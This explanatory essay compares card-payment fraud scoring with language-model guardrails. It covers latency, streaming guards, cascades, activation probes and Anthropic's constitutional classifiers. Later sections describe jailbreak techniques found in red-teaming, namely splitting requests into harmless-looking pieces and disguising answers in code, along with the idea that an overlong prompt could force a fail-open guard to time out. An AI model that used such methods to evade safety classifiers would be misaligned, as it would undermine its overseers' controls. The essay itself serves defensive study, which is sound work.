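# Real-time card fraud scoring and the filtering of language model misuse

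## How card payments are approved and how language models are filtered

Card fraud scoring estimates, while a customer waits at the checkout, how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard often computes the estimate, and the bank that issued the card (the issuer) uses it in deciding whether to approve the payment. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, do work that looks similar. They screen requests and answers for prohibited uses, such as writing malware, and block or alter some of them. A system that does this screening is called a guardrail.

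Banks have screened payments for longer than developers have filtered language models. Visa began using neural networks to assess the risk of payments in 1993, according to PaymentsJournal's trade-press article *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* (2019). Before that, cashiers looked up the card number in a book of stolen ones or telephoned a call centre. Some of the methods the payments industry has developed since then may suit language models, but others depend on features of card payments that a conversation with a model lacks. Telling which methods would transfer requires a fairly exact understanding of both processes.

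### From the checkout to the issuer and back

Suppose a customer buys shoes for $100 from an online shop. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its own bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer forwards the message to the card network, which passes it to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns to the shop along the same route.

This exchange is called authorization. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote for bank examiners, states that it happens before the purchase becomes final and that a third party sometimes answers for the issuer. American Express and a few others use a shorter version, in which one company is both issuer and acquirer.

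Card payments are checked for more than fraud. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, describes a series of automated tests that check that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough money or credit for the purchase, with fraud controls at various steps. So a decline may mean only that the customer has reached a credit limit. The issuer records declines as well as approvals, and Herbst-Murphy notes that these records help detect fraud later.

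Before the message reaches the issuer, Visa's system adds a fraud score. According to PaymentsJournal, the score runs from 1 (least risky) to 99, and a model calculates it from more than 500 attributes of the payment. These include the amount, the time of day, the type of transaction and whether the same account has bought from that shop before.

The issuer receives the score and decides whether to approve the payment. Visa's *Risk Essentials*, a product page for issuers, describes how the bank writes and tests its own rules, keeps its own lists of accounts to allow or block, and marks transactions for further review. One bank might therefore approve a payment with a score of 80 while another declines a very similar payment with the same score. Mastercard divides the work in the same way, and its scoring product helps banks to score and approve 143 billion transactions a year, according to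 Mastercard (2024). This division combines the network's data from thousands of banks with the issuer's knowledge of its own customer and of how much risk it is willing to take.

### After the approval

No money moves when a payment is approved. With an ordinary credit card, the shop stores its approved payments and sends them to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day. In a step called clearing, the acquirer passes them on to the network, which sorts them by issuer and tells each issuer what its customers have spent.

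Settlement, when the money moves, comes next. According to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the issuer pays the acquirer the value of the purchase minus one fee, and the acquirer pays the shop the value minus another. In most of the world, a payment with a PIN uses a single message for both the authorization and the clearing data, though the money still moves later.

Under the Mastercard rules that Herbst-Murphy describes, an issuer that approves a transaction must honour it if the merchant and the acquirer submit it within set periods. The acquirer can still review the transaction for fraud before it releases the funds to the merchant. The OCC advises that the acquirer's contract with the merchant should always allow this, and describes bank staff delaying settlement when a transaction looks suspicious.

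Finally, a customer who does not recognise a charge can dispute it with the issuer, which can reverse the payment through a chargeback. The chargeback is also evidence, weeks later, that the bank approved a fraud. This evidence is imperfect because customers and banks also use chargebacks for duplicate bills, processing errors and goods that never arrived.

### How much traffic, and how much fraud

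Visa alone processed 274.8 billion transactions in the twelve months to June 2026, 9% more than in the year before, according to Visa's *Operational Performance Data* (2026). That is an average of about 8,700 every second.

Very little card spending is fraudulent. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud on cards from banks in the European Economic Area at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. The worldwide rate looks about twice as high. Losses in 2024 were $33.41 billion on a card volume of $51.92 trillion, or roughly 0.064%, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the trade publication Nilson Report. The comparison is rough because the European figure covers the value of fraudulent payments, while the worldwide figure covers losses to issuers, merchants and processors.

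### One request to a language model

With a hosted language model, the user's request (the prompt) corresponds to the payment message. The provider's servers receive the prompt from a chat window or a program, then combine it with any earlier conversation and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see.

The model then produces its answer in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer. Most chat services show the text as the model produces it, a practice called streaming, so a user may be reading the first paragraph before the model has produced the last.

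A guardrail can act at several points along this path, and the earliest is the prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that detect specific kinds of violation during a conversation, and several can run at once. When a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from responding. On Anthropic's own products, software also compares a hash of each uploaded image, a kind of digital fingerprint, with hashes of known child sexual abuse material. This check is simpler because it only looks up an entry in a list, much like a cashier checking the book of stolen cards.

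A classifier can also check the answer while the model is generating it, and stop the model if the answer becomes harmful. This catches harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. Alternatively, the provider can check the complete answer before showing any of it, but then the user can't read it as it is generated.

Review after delivery comes too late to stop an answer, but it can still affect what the user can do next. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and it built an option to disable just that tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

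Language model filtering differs from the card system in two important ways. First, card networks set formats for the data that cross them, so the amount field always holds an amount, whereas a prompt is free text whose meaning may depend on something the user wrote ten messages earlier. Second, although moderation services for hire exist, one company commonly runs the model, runs the classifier and decides what to do when the classifier flags something. The card industry splits the last two jobs between the network and thousands of separate issuers.

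### Trained refusals and outside blocks

A chatbot can refuse a request without the guardrail being involved. Anthropic also trains Claude itself to decline to help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. The model generates this kind of refusal token by token, like any other answer, and there is no separate score. To change how readily the model refuses, the provider has to change the training or the system prompt.

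A classifier works outside the conversation, classifying text that a user or another model wrote. The provider can make it stricter or more lenient without retraining the model it protects. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, either by prompting or by specially fine-tuning them. It treats training and classifiers as complementary defences, and tests models before release to see whether the training holds up under pressure and whether a model needs additional guardrails.

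The classifier is therefore the counterpart of the fraud score. Card payments have no equivalent of the model's trained refusal, because approval happens outside the product being bought.

### Measuring a filter

Four quantities describe how well a filter for payments or prompts works, and a table of counts makes them easier to see. In the EBA and ECB data, about 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent in 2024, or 150 in a million. (The share by value was about twice that, so the average fraudulent payment was about twice as large as the average payment.) Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags 120 of those 150, along with 1,000 legitimate payments.

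| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 998,850 | 998,880 |
| Total | 150 | 999,850 | 1,000,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that is bad: 150 in 1,000,000, or 0.015%.
- **Recall** is the share of bad cases that the filter catches: 120 of 150, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of good cases that the filter flags by mistake: 1,000 of 999,850, or about 0.1%.
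- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact bad: 120 of 1,120, or about 11%.

This filter makes a mistake on only one legitimate payment in a thousand, and still almost nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. The reason is the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, the same filter would have a precision of about 89%. If one in a million were fraudulent, it would raise about 1,250 flags for every fraud it caught. At the European base rate, a filter that catches 80% of fraud must flag no more than about 12 in 100,000 legitimate payments for at least half of its flags to be correct.

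The same arithmetic applies to language models, but the inputs are harder to find. The table can include a base rate for payment fraud because European payment companies are legally required to report fraud to the authorities. Anthropic reports that its classifiers have trillions of input and output tokens to process, but it gives no rate of misuse.

Misuse of a language model is also less clearly defined than card fraud. A cardholder can usually say whether a payment was theirs, although scams are harder to classify because the real customer is deceived into paying. Misuse of a model is whatever the provider's policy prohibits, and a question about how a poison works could come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person.

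Trained refusals also complicate the counting. If the model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 6 of the other 10, the service has stopped 96% of the harmful requests, while the classifier has stopped 60% of those the model would have answered. A provider could reasonably publish either number as its recall, so a guardrail's recall figure is hard to interpret unless the provider states which requests it covers.

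### Testing whether a practice carries over

A practice that works for card payments may not work for a language model. Judging whether it will requires identifying the condition that makes it work for cards and checking whether that condition also holds for the model.

Card authorization works because the issuer decides before the customer receives anything, and because the authorization message already describes the whole payment, including the card, the shop and the amount. A check on a language model's prompt also happens before the user receives anything, but it cannot examine the answer, which is what might do harm, because the model has not written it yet. A check on the finished answer meets both conditions, provided that the user is willing to wait for it. Streaming breaks the first condition, because the user receives text while the classifier is still processing it.

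The comparison with card authorization therefore holds when the provider holds the answer back, but only partly when it does not. After approval, an acquirer that doubts the payment can still keep the $100 from the shop for a few days, whereas a model provider cannot withhold a paragraph that the user has already read.

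## What can be checked before an answer is due

A filter can use only what it can fetch and calculate before the decision is due. Its latency budget is the longest it can take without delaying or missing that decision. In a card payment, the fraud model uses only part of this budget, so a very fast model helps little if the bank's database is slow. Software must first fetch the card's history and turn it into features, the numbers and categories that a model takes as input, such as how many purchases were made with the card in the past hour. Messages also take time to travel between computers, and after the model produces a score, a set of rules converts it into a decision.

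### What the card networks' figures measure

The card networks publish times ranging from one millisecond to several seconds. Much of the difference exists because the figures cover different parts of the process.

Visa calculates its fraud score in about one millisecond, not including the time the bank takes to make its own decision. A separate Visa tool looks for attacks in which criminals use software to guess valid card numbers. It produces a score in 20 milliseconds, according to *Minute by minute*, a Visa-sponsored Axios article.

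Mastercard reports longer times. It says its Decision Intelligence Pro model takes less than 50 milliseconds to improve on the score from its existing system. In a product sheet, Mastercard (2025) advertises "decisions in under 125ms" without defining where the measurement starts and ends. For its Risk Decisioning platform, it gives an average of 100–120 milliseconds in the cloud.

End-to-end times are longer still. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that a payment typically takes under 300 milliseconds to go from the customer's tap, through Mastercard's systems, to the issuing bank. As described, that time does not include the bank's reply. Visa describes banks as approving or declining requests "within seconds", which allows for the whole exchange.

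Visa's one millisecond is the time for a calculation, while Mastercard's 300 milliseconds is an end-to-end time that includes a similar calculation, so the difference does not mean that Visa is 300 times faster. For guardrails, likewise, a guard's running time is comparable with a scoring time, and the delay that a user notices is comparable with an end-to-end time.

Payment companies fit more checks into the same time partly by running several at once. Mastercard runs every transaction through multiple AI models in parallel, according to its *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems*, so the wait depends on the slowest model rather than the combined time of all of them. The other method is to calculate things in advance. Visa's score draws on up to two years of account history, and Visa (2024) reports scoring 65,000 transactions a second. Visa presumably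 keeps summaries ready, since it could hardly search two years of purchases afresh in a millisecond.

### Ant International's 250 milliseconds

Ant International, a payments company whose businesses include Antom and AlipayHK, has published a more detailed account of how it uses the time available to score a payment. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model with about 7 billion parameters, of which about 1.7 billion are active for any one task. The model combines the past transactions of the user, the card and the device with a table of payment attributes and business statistics. It also uses a graph of how users are connected through their transactions.

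Every card payment triggers one scoring request, and the complete workflow must finish within 250 milliseconds:

1. Software calculates the features of the current payment, retrieves the three histories and looks up a stored summary of the user's place in the graph. Retrieving the histories typically takes 50–60 milliseconds.
2. The model computes a score on a graphics processor. It has a budget of 120 milliseconds and takes 47 on average, and 99% of requests finish within about 80.
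3. A separate system combines the score with the rules in force and decides what to do.

The slow cases matter more than the average, because a score that arrives after the decision can't affect it. A request at the 99th percentile of latency that follows a 60-millisecond retrieval has used about 140 milliseconds. That leaves 110 milliseconds for the remaining features, the messages between systems and the decision.

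Ant tested the model on live traffic between June 8 and October 14, 2026, randomly assigning payments to the new model or to one of two existing ones. The older existing model uses gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees. The other is a neural network for tabular data, in the style of the published model SAINT. All three had the same intervention budget, which allowed the system to intervene in a fixed 0.5% of payments.

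In the first stage, which lasted eight weeks, the models scored payments but triggered no interventions. Ant then waited to learn which payments were bad and counted how many fell in each model's riskiest 0.5%. In the second stage, the models' scores determined real decisions, and Ant compared the value of chargebacks as a share of successful payments.

| Model | Recall in the riskiest 0.5% (first stage) | Chargeback rate compared with trees (second stage) |
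|---|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | 7.39% | – |
| SAINT-style network | 16.52% | 12.7% lower |
| Antom 3-in-1 | 29.79% | 28.3% lower |

Picking payments at random would catch 0.5% of the bad ones. The trees caught about 15 times as many, and the new model about 60 times as many. Even so, within its budget, the new model missed about 70% of the bad payments.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the new model ranks payments better. The chargeback result is a little less certain because Ant counted chargebacks received by October 25, only eleven days after the test ended, when many disputes over the last payments would not yet have arrived. But this affects all three groups, and adjusting for differences in transaction dates only reduces the improvement from 28.3% to 26.1%. The company's headline figure, a 37.9% lower loss rate, pools results across several of its payment businesses.

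A separate test on stored data shows which parts of the new model made the difference, which the live test cannot show because its three models differ in many ways. The full model had a recall of 10.08% at the same budget, though this is not comparable with 29.79% because the data are a different sample. Without the graph, recall fell to 5.53%, and without the histories it fell to 1.79%. With only the table of payment attributes and business statistics, it was 0.33%, which is worse than picking at random. Results for the full model varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.24 percentage points, but the histories and the graph clearly matter.

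Much of the model's analysis is therefore done before the customer reaches the checkout. Ant computes the graph summaries offline, so its software only has to look one up at scoring time. The transaction histories are already in storage too, but the model processes them afresh for each payment, and this part of the model contributes most. Training also happens in advance. Before it learns from any fraud labels, the part of the model that handles histories learns to match the first part of a history with a summary of what the customer did next. On both groups of merchants where Ant tried this, a model prepared this way and trained on a quarter of the labels beat an unprepared version trained on all of them.

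Computing in advance has limits. In one sequence of payments that Han and colleagues examined, a buyer whose payment was rejected tried another card on the same device. After a second rejection, the buyer changed both card and device, and the third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. A graph summary computed before the first attempt would miss both rejections, but a freshly retrieved history can include them. Information about slower-changing habits stays useful for longer, and even month-old features remained useful in a test on data from the Spanish bank BBVA. Some customers also have no history to summarise. In one of Ant's datasets, which pooled merchants from travel, entertainment and other industries, 77% of the scored payments had an empty history.

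A language model provider could summarise an account's past behaviour in the same way, and the earlier turns of a conversation are available before the next prompt arrives. But the prompt and the answer are new text that a guard must process on the spot. They also tend to reveal more by themselves than a payment does. An amount and a shop's name rarely reveal a fraud without the account's history, while a request for ransomware can be obvious from one sentence. I expect precomputed features to help guardrails less than they help banks, except against misuse spread over many requests.

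### Checking an answer while the model generates it

A guardrail has much more time than a fraud model. At 50 tokens a second, a language model takes 3.2 seconds to generate a 160-token answer (roughly 120 words), more than ten times as long as Ant's entire workflow. The guardrail can check the beginning of the answer while the model generates the rest. But the provider cannot take back text once it is on the screen, so the guardrail has to check each piece of a streamed answer before it appears.

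Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compare three ways of scheduling the checks. Suppose that an answer has N tokens in M chunks, that the model generates v tokens a second, and that each check takes D seconds. Generation alone takes N/v seconds. The total time depends on when the guard runs:

- **After the answer:** N/v + D. The guard runs once, on the complete text.
- **Between sentences:** N/v + M × D. The model pauses after each chunk until the guard has finished.
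- **Alongside the answer:** N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v)). The guard checks one chunk while the model generates the next.

In the last formula, N/(M × v) is the time the model needs to generate one chunk. If a check takes less time than that, Δ is zero and the user doesn't wait for it. If it takes longer, the user waits for the difference. The final D is added because the model generates no further text while the guard checks the last chunk.

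In the test data of Yu and colleagues, the average answer has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. The chunks are short because the software splits text at commas as well as full stops. The table applies the formulas at two speeds and gives the time until the user sees the first words, assuming that the provider shows only text that has passed a check.

| When the guard runs | Total, 50 tokens/s | First words | Total, 500 tokens/s | First words |
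|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After the answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Between sentences | 3.78 s | 0.24 s | 0.90 s | 0.06 s |
| Alongside the answer | 3.24 s | 0.24 s | 0.60 s | 0.06 s |

At 50 tokens a second, checking alongside the answer is the best option. The model needs 200 milliseconds to write each chunk, so a 36-millisecond check finishes well before the next chunk is ready. The total time is the same as with a single check at the end, but the user starts reading three seconds earlier.

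At 500 tokens a second, the model finishes a chunk in 20 milliseconds and then waits 16 more for the guard. Fifteen of these waits add 0.24 seconds. The guard falls behind above about 278 tokens a second (ten tokens per 0.036 seconds), so faster models need faster guards or longer chunks. For a short answer, the provider could instead hold everything back, since few users would object to waiting 0.36 seconds.

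These are estimates, because Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers instead of timing a live service. At 320 tokens a second, they report an added delay of 102.5 milliseconds, slightly less than their formula's 107. The formula also uses averages. Even if the average check is fast enough, a long check may follow a two-word chunk and make the user wait. The checks still use computing time when they run alongside the model. Sixteen take 576 milliseconds, compared with 36 for one.

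SentGuard is a fine-tuned guard model with 4 billion parameters. Averaged over five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point. It can still release a chunk that looks harmless but turns out to be part of something dangerous. Its method of dividing text also has no special rules for code, which matters if the provider is worried about malware.

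### Judging an unfinished answer

Checking more often catches harm sooner, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, sixteen checks would flag it with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. With a check on every token, even a 0.1% false alarm rate per check would give a harmless answer of 1,024 tokens a 64% chance of being stopped. Successive checks on the same answer are not independent, so the true increase is smaller, but a guard that works well on complete answers may still work badly when it checks them as they are generated.

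Kelp (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a small detector of 20 million parameters that reads the activations of the model it guards, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It adds little delay because the guarded model has already done most of the computation. With Kelp running, the time to generate 1,024 tokens rose from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, an increase of about 0.4 milliseconds a token.

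After each token, Kelp updates a running memory of the evidence, so a single odd word does not necessarily trigger an alarm. In simplified form, the new memory is (1 − z) × old memory + z × new evidence, where z lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the new evidence is strong.

Li and colleagues had labels only for whole answers, so they could not train Kelp on the exact token where harm begins. Instead, they trained it to treat the first ten tokens as harmless, to classify the last ten according to the answer's label, and to avoid switching back and forth in between. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter. On answers to one set of prompts, a version with ordinary training scored 0.84 when judged on its final verdict, but only 0.51 when a flag on any token counted as flagging the whole answer. With their method, the scores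 were 0.85 and 0.83.

A guard can also try to predict where an answer is going. Many streaming guards look for the point at which the text has already become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate the expected harm of the likely continuations:

risk of a partial answer = average harm score of the complete answers it could lead to

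To produce the training data, four language models each completed a partial answer four times, and another guard scored the results. The target for the partial answer was the average score, so if 12 of the 16 completions scored 1 and the others 0, the target was 0.75. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it would get a high score because most ways of finishing it are harmful.

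StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful answers on time, meaning before the end of the first harmful sentence, and missed 4.9% entirely. A comparable guard that looks for the point where harm begins flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers on a test designed to provoke false alarms, so StreamGuard's improvement did not come from flagging more answers overall. The gain is modest, and a user might still read most of the first harmful sentence before an on-time flag. The guards in this comparison took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, fast enough to check every token at ordinary generation speeds.

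Designers can choose how pessimistic to make the forecast. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the worst of the 16 completions instead of the average, the guard was on time in 95.1% of cases, but its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which is far too slow for these checks. Na (2026) timed one at 10.12 seconds per verdict in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. Sixteen such checks would take more than two and a half minutes. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a verdict in a single pass in 67.6 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate than the reasoning guard at judging answers (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, on a scale of 100). The reasoning guard did better on prompts, 78.7 to 75.9. A provider could therefore use slow reasoning only on prompts, which need just one check, although a ten-second wait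 before the first word would be acceptable only for a few suspicious ones.

Frequent checks can interrupt many harmless answers. When ResponseGuard ran after every sentence, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were complete, typically after only 7% of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. No bank would accept that rate of false declines, and Ant's system may intervene in only 0.5% of payments. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because safety benchmarks contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects and few on everyday topics such as recipes or holiday plans. Na also chose a threshold that favours early stopping. Still, a guard that interrupted this many harmless answers in ordinary traffic would be unusable as an automatic block.

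### When the verdict is late or missing

Some checks will miss their deadline, so the system needs a rule for what to do then. On card networks, if an issuer does not reply, the network can decide on its behalf, a practice called stand-in processing. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, the practice is as old as Visa's processing network, and issuers set the parameters themselves.

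A card network may decide a payment on behalf of an issuer that is online but slow to reply. Increase, which provides card-issuing software, lists its own failure to process a request in time among the reasons for such a stand-in decision by Visa. *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout*, a patent, describes one possible sequence. A timer runs while the network waits for the issuer, and the system can extend it. If the issuer still hasn't replied when the timer ends, software approves or denies the payment using the issuer's rules.

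When an issuer is unavailable, traditional stand-in processing decides on its behalf using simple rules, which make it more cautious than the issuer. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, issuers approve 93% of payments when they are available, but traditional stand-in processing approved only 67%. Visa counted 101 million payments a year during outages. If those averages apply to all of them, stand-in processing declined about 26 million more payments a year than the issuers would have. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, all 600,000 payments were declined.

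In 2020 Visa introduced a model that predicts an issuer's decision when the issuer is unavailable. It learns from each account's past transactions whether the bank would approve or decline a payment, including declines unrelated to suspected fraud. Visa reports that the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, compared with about 93% for a system that approved everything. Stronger evidence comes from an outage at a European bank, during which approvals rose by more than 30% for online and other remote payments and by 20% for payments in person. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorization* describes a similar service that considers over 200 variables and lets issuers share account balances with it in advance.

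A missing fraud score is less serious than an unavailable issuer, because an issuer without the network's score can still run its other checks. In May 2023 a fault at Mastercard left some payments without a Decision Intelligence score. Pomelo (2023), a Latin American payments company, told its customers that some payments might have failed or been declined earlier in the incident, but that it expected the missing scores to cause no more failures or declines.

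A guardrail that times out can either let the text through (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). SentGuard releases only text that has passed a check, so a short delay is fairly harmless because the user sees a pause but no unchecked text. If the guard's servers go down, however, the text stays paused, and the provider has to choose between running the service without the guard and not running it. The guard can also return "uncertain", and the provider can decide whether to block text that gets this verdict.

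Letting most traffic through is defensible when the filter fails briefly, because few requests are likely to be harmful and the model's trained refusals still work, much as the issuer's other checks still work when a score is missing. But on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a single unchecked answer could do more damage than a few minutes of refusals. The provider could run a small, fast classifier on separate servers as its own stand-in, to block answers on those subjects and let the rest through.

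As with stand-in processing, the provider has to set these rules before a failure happens, and has to consider that a user may cause one deliberately. If an extremely long prompt can make the guard time out, letting unchecked text through gives users a way around the guard.

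## Screening everything cheaply and a few cases closely

A guard that reasons for ten seconds before each verdict is too slow and expensive to run on every prompt, but a provider could run it on one prompt in twenty. To choose those prompts, the provider needs a cheaper check that scores every prompt. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The first stage lets most prompts through and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage, which makes or helps make the final decision.

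### Cost and recall

Let c1 be the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second, and e the share of cases that the first stage escalates. Every case incurs c1, and a share e also incurs c2, so the average cost per case is:

cost = c1 + e × c2

Running the second stage on everything would cost c2, so the cascade is cheaper whenever c1 is less than (1 − e) × c2. If the first check costs a tenth as much as the second and escalates 5% of traffic, the cascade costs 0.15 × c2. The same formula gives the average delay, but averages are less useful there. If the second stage takes ten seconds and checks 5% of prompts, it adds half a second on average, but one prompt in twenty is delayed by ten seconds and the rest aren't delayed at all.

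To block a bad case, the first stage must escalate it and the second must confirm it. Let r1 be the recall of the first stage, and r2 the share of escalated bad cases that the second stage confirms:

final recall = r1 × r2

The cascade's final recall cannot be greater than the first stage's recall, r1, because the second stage's recall, r2, cannot be greater than 1. If the first stage escalates 90% of bad cases, the cascade catches 90% of all bad cases with a perfect second stage, and 85.5% with a second stage that confirms 95% of the bad cases it receives.

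The false alarm rates of the two stages also multiply, which keeps the combined rate low. If the first stage wrongly escalates 5% of harmless cases and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the cascade blocks only 0.05% of harmless cases. A designer can set the first stage's threshold low, so that it misses little misuse, and rely on the second stage to clear most of the false alarms. The cost of running the second stage limits how low the threshold can go, because when misuse is rare, almost everything the first stage escalates is harmless.

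### Rules, models and analysts in payments

Banks use the same arrangement. Rules and a fast model check every payment while the customer waits, and the bank can mark doubtful ones for review by a slower model or an analyst, who can read the account's history or call the customer.

The filter in the earlier example flagged 1,120 payments in a million, including 120 of the 150 frauds. If analysts recognise 90% of the frauds they see, they catch 108 of the 150, or 72%. Better analysts could raise that to 80% at most, because the other 30 frauds never reach them.

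Analysts are also expensive. At five minutes each, 1,120 reviews take 93 hours. At Visa's volume, the same flag rate would keep about 2,900 analysts busy at every hour of the day, mostly with legitimate payments. An analyst can't finish a review before the authorization is due, so the review has to come afterwards, while the acquirer can still withhold payment from the shop or the shop can still hold back the parcel.

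Some companies can do without a cascade. Ant International runs its large fraud model on every card payment, but each payment needs only one score. A guardrail that checks whole conversations has far more to process. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system, described in 2025, increased the computing power needed to run the service by 23.7%.

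### Checking the answer together with the prompt

That first system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples it generated from written rules (a "constitution") about what the model may and may not help with. The classifiers were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that a model would normally refuse. They reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but also refused an additional 0.38% of traffic.

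Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first attacked the older design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the prompt.

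Both attacks make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between the two attacks, since it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's performance less.

They solved this by replacing the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, taking the prompt into account each time. An answer in code words is much easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the code. The software stores its work on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier, a version of the small model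 Claude Haiku 3.5, already worked well in this role. But it was larger than the old answer classifier, so the cost of the safeguards rose by 50%.

To test each system, Anthropic offered outside participants up to $25,000–35,000 for a single method that made the model answer eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

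### A small model in front of a larger one

The next version was a two-stage cascade. The first stage was a model about a third of the size and cost of the second, which was an exchange classifier built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. At that threshold, it escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

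With c2 as the unit, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The formula matches the total saving less closely. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and the updated second-stage model alone accounted for a factor of about 3. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 2.3. Rounding in the published inputs could explain the difference.

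Even if the first stage escalated nothing, this cascade would still use a third as much compute as running the second stage on everything. Reducing compute much further therefore required a first stage that used less.

### A probe in place of the small model

A linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, as Kelp does, but is much simpler. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one score per token. A positive score means harm is more likely than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

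Training the probe raises the same difficulty that Kelp's designers faced, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to include instructions for a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. First, they averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not condemn an answer. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which needs only one stored number. Second, they weighted the training error at each token by how harmful the probe currently judged the text to be:

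weight at token t = exp(s_t / τ) / (sum of exp(s / τ) over all tokens)

Here s_t is the averaged score at token t, and the constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. In an exchange with only three scores, −4, −4 and 2, the third would receive 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, training therefore raises scores mainly where they are already high, rather than in the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. This suits streaming, where a single flag ends the answer.

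The researchers compared the probe with the two separate classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose attempts they had not used in training. To make the comparison fair, they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage model and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, and more succeeded when it used activations from only some of the model's layers. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

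In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero, and the probe gives a score of 2. If the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 0.2 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the exchange continues. The second-stage classifier can therefore overrule the probe, but only with fairly high confidence.

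### Cost and results of the final system

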